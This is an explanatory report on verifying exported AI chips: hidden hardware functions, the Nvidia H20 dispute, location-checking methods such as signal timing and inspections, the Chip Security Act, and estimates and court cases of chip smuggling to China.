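A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no technique for imaging all of them without destroying the chip. An examiner can photograph each layer with a scanning microscope and then remove it to reach the next, but it is unclear whether this would work for an entire advanced chip. Even if it did, the receiving state could no longer use the chip it had examined. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no tampering in one is only weak evidence that another was not modified.

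Destroying a few chips to examine them would be more informative if the designer had put the same hidden function into every chip, because any sample would then contain it. The examiner would still have to recognize that function among billions of transistors, which would be very difficult without the original design to show what each part is for.

Designers guard that information as a trade secret. Harack and colleagues expect chip companies and their governments to intensely resist any inspection that might reveal it. These companies include Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's most advanced chips. When the buyer is a rival state, full disclosure could also defeat the purpose of export controls by helping the buyer make its own chips.

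Testing how a chip behaves cannot rule out a hidden function. Suppose a chip shuts down when it receives a particular 64-bit code. A tester trying a billion codes per second would need about 585 years to try all of the roughly 18 billion billion possible codes. A particular date, or a combination of events that no tester thought of, could also trigger the shutdown.

Scher and Thiergart describe the same difficulty in planning a data center that rival states could both trust. The states would need confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain had introduced a weakness. Gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration. Processors with published designs offer a precedent but are far slower than current AI chips.

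A receiving state can instead try to make a hidden function harmless. A chip built to spy must send information out of the building, and a remote off switch must receive a command. Disconnecting the data center from outside networks, or filtering all traffic through equipment the state trusts, may block both. Scher and Thiergart therefore think several layers of ordinary security might suffice even if the chips themselves were insecure.

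Isolating the data center from the internet protects better against spying than against sabotage. A tampered chip could shut down on a timer, which needs no outside signal, or in response to a code hidden in the ordinary text or images it processes. Isolation also prevents the data center from serving customers over the internet, which may be why the buyer wanted the chips.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips in China

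These difficulties became a public dispute in 2025. In May, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed computer chips, was planning a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking exported AI chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company sold to China. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the alleged security risks and provide supporting evidence, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

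The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, refers to serious security problems in Nvidia's chips. Its specific grounds are that American lawmakers had called for location tracking and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. Neither shows that the H20 contained such a function, but both would worry a buyer who could not look inside the chip.

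Nvidia denied the allegation. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) or a kill switch (a means of disabling it remotely) would help hackers, because anyone who discovered it could use it. The company compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. This is a good reason for Nvidia not to install a backdoor, but it does not prove that there is none, and an outside buyer cannot check the denial.

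The denial became harder to believe in early August, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, confirmed that American officials were discussing possible software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

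Security may not have been their only motive, since the same advice helps Chinese chipmakers. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* also describes Beijing as wary of American control over its supply of advanced chips, a concern that would remain even if no chip had been tampered with. The trade continued despite the warnings. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2026, after months of uncertainty from Beijing, Nvidia confirmed an order from China for the more powerful H200. Keeping foreign chips out of sensitive work while buying them for other purposes is a reasonable response to a risk that nobody can confirm or rule out.

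In the United States, the argument moved to the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require safeguards against the diversion of exported AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies to Nvidia in *The Chip Security Act* that a software update could let a chip confirm its approximate location by extending its existing attestation features. The fund says the software would be open about its purpose, controlled by the owner, and unable to read the chip's data or switch the chip off. It rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip because that device was meant to let the government read private messages.

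The fund is right that a location function the buyer knows about is not a backdoor in the usual sense, but two of its other points are weaker. It says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out interpreting the act as requiring them. A manufacturer could still add one, and another law could require it. The fund also quotes Nvidia as accepting that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors. The quotation starts just after the word "optional" in Nvidia's post, and a feature required by law is not optional.

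Foster, who cosponsors the act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement the act's anti-smuggling measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. If Foster's account is accurate, it weakens the industry's claim that the measures may be infeasible, but it is not evidence that chips already in China contain them.

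The act was still under negotiation as part of the annual defense bill that month, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip bills for the same bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

### Safeguards that look like threats

The receiving state has more reason to care what the sender could do with a function than whether it counts as a backdoor. The secret key that proves a chip genuine at delivery also lets the sender recognize that chip later. Location software that would expose a smuggler could also tell a foreign government where an honest buyer keeps its hardware. A chip that needs a renewable license is less useful to a thief, but the sender could disable it for the rightful owner by refusing to renew the license.

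Software updates create a similar conflict. The receiving state needs them to fix security flaws, but an update could add a function that was absent when the chips passed their tests. If the state refuses updates, its chips keep any flaws that attackers have since discovered. The state would therefore have to examine each new version before installing it, so delivery checks, at least for firmware, would continue as long as the chips are in use.

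Isolating the chips from outside networks is the receiver's best protection against hidden functions, but it also prevents the chips from reporting their location to the sender. The two sides could agree on inspections instead, though the receiving state would then have to admit foreign inspectors to keep its chips isolated. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act would allow on-site audits for data centers without outside connections.

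The parties could reduce the conflict by moving the sender's safeguards out of the AI chip and into a separate, simpler device. Harack and colleagues note that examiners can reliably image a chip that has a single layer and much larger features than today's best chips, so both sides could inspect such a device directly. Engineers from both states could build it together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear verification, or publish the design and pay outsiders to find its flaws. The device would probably be slower than an advanced chip and could take a long time to develop. Work on the equipment for verifying the 1987 missile treaty began years before the two governments signed it. The receiving state would know what the sender's safeguard does, but would still have to trust or isolate the AI chip itself.

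## Checking that delivered chips stay where they were sent

After a receiving state accepts a shipment, the sending state needs to know that the chips remain in approved places. It can send inspectors, watch by video, call back randomly chosen chips, rely on software that reports what is installed, or time how quickly a chip answers a signal. Each method requires a list of where each chip should be, such as a chip registry. The US government has only part of such a list. Avellar and Grunewald point out that license applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received in total, but ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require a log of what is on site today. Foreign data centers that BIS has approved in advance are an exception, and must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

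The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings. "Novel" means that nobody yet uses the method to enforce export controls, although the technology or the legal framework for it exists.

| Method | What a passed check shows | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The sampled chips are in the building that day | Established | High | Labor costs, staged equipment |
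| Remote video | Equipment with the right labels is in view | Relatively established | Medium | Faked video, replicas |
| Short-notice return | The requested chips were within a day or two's travel | Novel | High | Swapped labels, chips flown in |
| Inventory software | A server reports the expected chips | Not rated | Not rated | The owner controls the server |
| Signal timing | A device with the chip's secret key is within a certain distance | Novel | High | Chips that are off, stolen keys |

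### Visiting the data center

Before an inspection, the company sends the inspectors its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the server racks, shipping logs, and the names of the employees who will guide them. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list and photograph what they find. They report any discrepancies, which can lead to a further visit or affect license renewal.

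Inspections need trained people who can travel, and BIS has few of them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend saving visits for high-risk exports and for cases where another method has raised suspicion. They also propose that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such accreditation system exists yet.

An inspection shows where the chips are on one day. If the company knows the date weeks ahead, it may be able to bring diverted chips back or borrow similar ones from another site. Short notice makes this harder, if the receiving state lets the inspectors in quickly. The company could also show inspectors replicas, a tactic alleged in the Super Micro indictment. Inspectors can guard against this by checking that the equipment works, examining the labels for tampering and, most reliably, using attestation to verify the identity of a powered-on chip.

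### How many chips to check

Inspectors rarely have time to examine every chip, so they need to know how much they can learn from a sample. Let *f* be the share of listed chips that are missing, and let *q* be the chance that checking for a missing chip reveals that it is gone. If the company has put a replica in its place, *q* may be well below 1.

A randomly chosen serial number exposes a violation with probability *f* × *q*, because the chip must be missing and the check must reveal it. The check finds nothing with probability 1 − *fq*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all find nothing with probability (1 − *fq*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore:

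1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of the chips are missing and the inspectors check 300. If every check on a missing chip reveals that it is missing, the chance of finding at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one in five of those checks does, the chance falls to about 45% (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰), and the inspectors would have to check about 1,500 chips to get back to 95%.

Since *f* and *q* enter the formula only as a product, an inspector can justify spending up to five times as long on a check that is five times as likely to expose a fake. Switching on 300 machines is better than reading 1,500 stickers unless switching on a machine takes more than five times as long as reading a sticker.

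A sample of 300 chips is about as informative for a fleet of 100,000 as for one of 10,000, as long as the missing share is the same. But 1% of the larger fleet is 1,000 chips, enough for a substantial computing cluster. If the sending state wants to detect the loss of 100 chips from the larger fleet, *f* is only 0.1%, and a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of finding any of them, even with perfect checks.

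The formula overstates the chance of discovery if one trick can defeat every check. Suppose the same workshop made all the replicas, so that the inspectors' method can recognize either all of them or none, and the chance that it can recognize them is 20%. If 1% of the chips are missing and the inspectors check 300, the chance of discovery is about 19%, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 20%. Adding a different kind of test would help more than checking more chips in the same way.

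### Watching by video

Checking chips by video saves the cost of travel. Permanently installed cameras can film the chips, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear material, using cameras in housings that reveal tampering. UN inspectors in Iraq also used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the data center, following an auditor's instructions.

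The company could replace the live picture with a recording or with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest several defenses:

- Each fixed camera holds a secret key that identifies it as the source of the footage, and stands in view of another camera.
- Laser scanners create a virtual fence around the equipment, so that a cheat would have to deceive two kinds of sensor at once.
- During a walkthrough, the auditor makes unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular server or holding up a code.

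The IAEA's purpose-built cameras are not on the market, and Avellar and Grunewald could not confirm that the commercial model they consider most suitable records its location in the footage. The footage needs a location because a genuine picture of a server room does not show which country the room is in. A good replica with the right sticker also looks the same as a real chip on camera, so *q* may be low unless the staff also switch the machine on and check the identity the chip reports.

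### Calling chips back at random

A government can ask owners to send some of their chips to an inspector instead of inspecting them on site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a proposal in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would examine the chip and return it. A late or missing chip would trigger an investigation.

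Taking chips away for examination would probably cause little disruption, because data centers already replace broken ones. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could also lend the owner a spare while it examined the original.

Random returns are better suited to checking a whole country than a single data center, because they add proportionally less to the normal number of replacements. A data center with 10,000 chips would normally replace about 45 a year. Calling back another 45 would have only a 36% chance of revealing that 1% were missing, even if every check worked. Calling back 300 instead would raise the chance to 95%, but the data center would then be removing nearly eight times as many chips as usual. In a country with 200,000 chips, the same 300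 requests would add only a third to the normal 900 replacements. Removing one chip may also be more disruptive in newer systems, where dozens of chips work as a unit in a single liquid-cooled rack.

The deadline makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. A flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a well-organized smuggler could bring a chip back within two days. Doing this for every request would mean repeatedly pulling chips out of working servers and taking them through customs. The owner could instead move the missing chip's label to another chip, or send a replica. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize these substitutes, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

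### Asking the servers what they contain

Data-center operators already use software to track their equipment. A small program on each server can report the serial numbers of its chips, their temperature and workload, and the network address the server is using. Such a program costs little and can run all the time.

The owner controls the computer that produces the report, so a dishonest owner could change the program or replay old data from chips that have left. If each chip signs its part of the report with its own key, faking the chip's identity becomes much harder, but the report still does not show where the chip is. A network address is poor evidence of location, because the owner can route traffic through a server in another country.

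The satellite signals that could be used to locate chips are weak inside buildings, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) concludes that locating chips by measuring communication delays is much less precise than using GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough for export controls.

### Timing a signal

The timing method depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a request for an attestation and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

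If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 200*t* kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 100*t* kilometers from the landmark. A reply after 1 millisecond puts it within 100 kilometers. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance calculated for each.

Delays can only make the chip seem farther away. Cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment takes time to forward a message, and the chip needs time to sign it. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is close, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fiber. An answer after 5 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, but one after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a chip in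 Singapore with a slow connection.

Even a quick reply may not show which country a chip is in. Malaysia's large data-center hub in Johor is across the water from Singapore, well within the 100 kilometers that a 1-millisecond reply allows. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best. Light covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so small delays in the equipment can affect the result. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighboring buildings apart.

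The Verifier should base the limit on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed. If the Verifier bases it on typical internet delays instead, a smuggler could use a faster private line to make a distant chip look near. A cautious Verifier would use the speed of light in air, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, because radio links and some newer cables are faster than ordinary fiber. A 1-millisecond round trip would then prove only that the chip is within 150 kilometers.

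Someone who takes over a landmark can falsify its measurements directly, which makes it hard for two states to decide where to put landmarks. Those inside the receiving state give the tightest limits on where a chip could be, but that state might tamper with them. Landmarks in a neighboring country are safer for the sending state but give looser limits. The two states could jointly guard some landmarks, or compare results from landmarks that different parties control.

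Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the network would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year. These figures do not include the staff who would follow up on failed checks.

### Chips that are switched off

A chip can respond to a landmark only when it has power, a network connection and the right software. Timing therefore cannot show the location of a chip in a crate, on a ship or in a warehouse. If smugglers take a chip before it reaches its data center, it may never respond.

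If a shipment should be running by June and 200 chips have still not responded in July, the sending state can use a registry to identify which serial numbers to ask about. But the buyer may just be waiting for a power connection, and a chip may stop responding later because it is broken or in storage. The sending state could require a first response by a certain date and a physical check of any chip still in storage after that.

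US authorities have hidden trackers in some server shipments. Such trackers can cover part of the journey, but they help only with shipments that already look suspicious. A treaty partner might accept openly declared trackers on every crate, which could come off once the chips are installed and responding to the landmarks.

Inspectors can detect smuggling with fewer checks if they focus on silent chips, even though some of those chips are offline for ordinary reasons. Suppose smugglers have taken 100 of 100,000 chips and 1% of the remaining chips are offline for ordinary reasons. About 1,100 chips are then silent, and one in eleven of them is missing. If inspectors check 300 chips chosen at random from the whole fleet, they have a 26% chance of discovering the smuggling. If they check only 30 of the silent chips, chosen at random, the chance is 94%. Both figures assume that every check on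 a missing chip exposes it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend layering checks in this way, using timing continuously as a first check, video periodically as confirmation, and visits where something looks wrong.

### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

Timing shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. A cheap device holding a stolen key near the landmark would respond promptly even if the chip were running in another country.

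A hardware fingerprint makes this harder. Two chips of the same design are never identical, because tiny variations in manufacturing make some circuits slightly faster than others. A circuit called a physical unclonable function turns these variations into numbers. In one version, the chip derives its key from these numbers each time it starts, so a thief finds no stored key when the chip is off. In another, before selling the chip, the manufacturer records how it responds to many inputs. The Verifier later uses each input only once, so a thief who has seen old responses cannot repeat them.

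The smuggler might try to forward the Verifier's question from a device near the landmark to the real chip abroad. But the detour takes time, so the Verifier would detect it if the chip normally produces its response quickly and with little variation. If the time the chip takes varies by 1 millisecond, the distance is uncertain by about 100 kilometers.

Fingerprints also have weaknesses. Circuits change slightly with age and temperature, so the Verifier has to accept near matches, which makes forgery somewhat easier. With some designs, an attacker who has collected enough responses can train a program to predict the rest. The special circuit has to be built into the chip when it is made, so it cannot protect chips already abroad. For those, a Verifier might use software to measure small differences in speed or power use, though these are likely to identify a chip less reliably.

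### Which method gives more for the money

CSET compared the methods in a 2026 report, which co-author Jacob Feldgoise discusses in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. According to the report, an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers applied these four criteria to physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four. None of the other methods met the security criterion, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

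The researchers compared timing with inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. CSET's page on export controls summarizes the recommendation as a timing system with small numbers of physical inspections.

The result is plausible because an inspector has to spend time on every additional chip, whereas a landmark can query one more at almost no cost. Testing so many scenarios also shows that the ranking does not depend on one particular guess, such as the cost of a visit. The result still comes from a model, though, and a sending state cares about more than detections per dollar. A flaw in the chip software could defeat timing checks for a whole generation of chips at once, while a smuggler has to deceive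 each team of inspectors separately. Inspectors can also collect evidence for a prosecution, which a missing reply does not provide.

CSET considers returning chips by mail insufficiently secure, while Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. The security of this method depends largely on how the chip is checked when it arrives. If embassy staff only read the serial number, CSET's judgment seems right, because a different chip with a swapped label would pass. If they switch the chip on and verify its identity, a fake would be much harder to produce, and the remaining risk is that the owner flew the real chip in for the check. A government can accept that risk if it wants to make large-scale smuggling expensive, but not if it needs to know where a chip has been since the last check.

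None of the methods will stop all smuggling. Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion, but that nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. The interview includes an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Avellar and Grunewald report that developers built a basic timing-based location check for Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia then confirmed it was working on its own version, which measures delays between chips and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia introduced this software, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as an option for customers. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it combines data from the servers with communication delays to assess whether chips are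 at their authorized locations.

Nvidia has since moved toward requiring the software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, that customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that Nvidia staff will continue to visit customers after delivery.

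This is a substantial test of the technology, but it leaves large gaps. The 100,000 chips are less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. The announcement also does not extend the requirement to other buyers, such as a shell company that claims to be building a private data center. A company that sells the chips has a commercial reason not to check thoroughly for violations by valuable customers. Another government would need access to the measurements, or an auditor it trusts, to rely on the results.

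### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some of these voluntary checks mandatory. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

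Despite its reputation as a tracking bill, the act would not necessarily put location software on every chip. The mechanisms it allows include:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company (or another that Commerce considers reliable) that keeps secure control of them
- signal timing with a trusted landmark server.

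The Commerce Department could require different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. For example, it might let an American cloud company vouch for its own data center in Malaysia but require an unknown local buyer nearby to use signal timing.

The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules, and a year to issue them and put the requirement into effect. If the act became law in December 2026, these deadlines would fall around July, September and December 2027. Two years after enactment, the department would have to assess whether stronger mechanisms are needed. Because the requirement applies when a chip is exported or transferred, it would largely not cover chips already abroad unless they moved again.

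A clause in the act bars reading it as requiring kill switches or location technology that needs new hardware, which would rule out a mandate for built-in hardware fingerprints under this act.

Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, makes the sound criticism that the March version calls for "periodic" audits, which a company could predict and prepare for, rather than random ones. Rehman also objects that the main deadline has grown from 180 days to a year, and that Commerce is allowed but not required to keep a record of each chip's location and user.

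The June text is also weaker in two other ways. The March version required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas the June version requires it only as far as is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations. The March version also required Commerce to make companies report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The June version makes this optional by stating that the rules "may" include it. A smuggled chip will usually fail the check, but without a duty to report failures, the government might not learn of them.

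### The objections and the bill's progress

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's own software has since made this hard to defend as a general claim. The association could still argue that the software was made for willing customers and has not been tested against determined smugglers.

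Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale and adds that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. The second point is correct, but a location check would still expose a chip that had left its approved country, and such chips are a large part of the smuggling problem.

Critics also fear government surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies would receive the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text does not guarantee this, because it would let Commerce verify the location of exported chips in whatever way it considers appropriate, keep a record of their locations and users, and demand the necessary information from companies. A foreign government could reasonably assume that American officials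 could see where its chips are. The text would require Commerce to clarify how the rules would apply in countries that have data-privacy laws or require data to stay within their borders.

The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write rules, process licenses, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The list does not mention investigating failed location checks, which could become the largest task if many chips stop responding.

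CBO estimates that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost companies less than a legal threshold of $214 million a year. This estimate covers only companies that do not need an export license and would have to answer requests for information. It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on the security mechanisms themselves, because by law new conditions on a license do not count as a mandate.

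Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found that they unduly harmed American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not solved the problem of competing foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Commerce could recommend more flexible export rules for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms. Those rules might be a receiving state's best reason to accept the checks.

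As of December 4, 2026, the act was close to passing. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the defense bill and that Senator Tim Scott's endorsement was the last approval they needed. Scott then opened a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Congress had not yet released the final text of the defense bill, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

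## What the record of diverted chips shows about these checks

Nobody has a full count of the AI chips that have reached China in breach of US export controls. Researchers have estimated the total from the public record, which consists mainly of criminal cases, trade data and journalists' interviews with sellers. Two large cases also show in some detail how suspicious buyers got past the people whose job was to check.

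### How Epoch AI estimated the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chips diverted to China, a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

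Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways, from diversions and from resales. For the diversion estimate, it listed a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, together involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents (180,000 to 1.6 million).

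The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers look for customers openly and journalists can find them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding an allowance for chips that end users import without a middleman, it estimated about 700,000 H100-equivalents (230,000 to 2.3 million).

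Epoch AI combined the two estimates by simulating each many times and averaging the results, giving more weight to the diversion side. Averaging narrows the range, which makes sense only if the two estimates go wrong for different reasons. They largely do, but some of the same news reports inform both, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

### How much depends on the detection rate

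Suppose 150,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000 (150,000 / 0.25). If they have found a tenth, it is 1.5 million, and if 80%, less than 190,000. Epoch AI allowed for detection rates from 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, so this assumption accounts for most of the range in its diversion estimate.

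The 25% estimate is based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where estimated detection rates are 25% and 33%. Epoch AI argues that the detection rate for chips should be higher than for some other illegal trades, because an investigator who catches a repeat smuggler can often uncover earlier shipments. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has data on chip smuggling that would favor 25% over 15% or 50%.

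The true number of diverted chips could be lower than the documented total, because courts have not tested most of the allegations. Epoch AI is therefore more cautious than CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, who told Tavenner that the documented cases set a minimum. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents documented. If Nvidia is right that it eventually found Megaspeed's missing chips, the total falls by about two fifths.

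Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
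| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | ChinaTalk: 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers carried newer chips. It judged that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which a Financial Times investigation had found widely available in China. The similar chip counts only weakly confirm each other, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

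The trade that all three estimates describe was probably small a few years ago. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023) gave a rough estimate that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. It also predicted larger and better organized schemes.

### The Super Micro case

In the March 2026 indictment over replica servers, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro. Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme:

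1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro delivered the servers to Company-1, often by way of its facilities in Taiwan.
3. Company-1 used a logistics company to repack them in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to customers in China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025. They also allege in the indictment that most of the servers ended up there but give no total, so Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did.

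According to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-center space.

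The defendants allegedly set out thousands of the replicas for a company audit in August 2025, then reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

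Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it. Sun's plea does not prove the case against the other two or show how much of the $2.5 billion in hardware reached China.

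### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, appears to be unconnected to Company-1. The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of possible export violations, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), which mentions no charges. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

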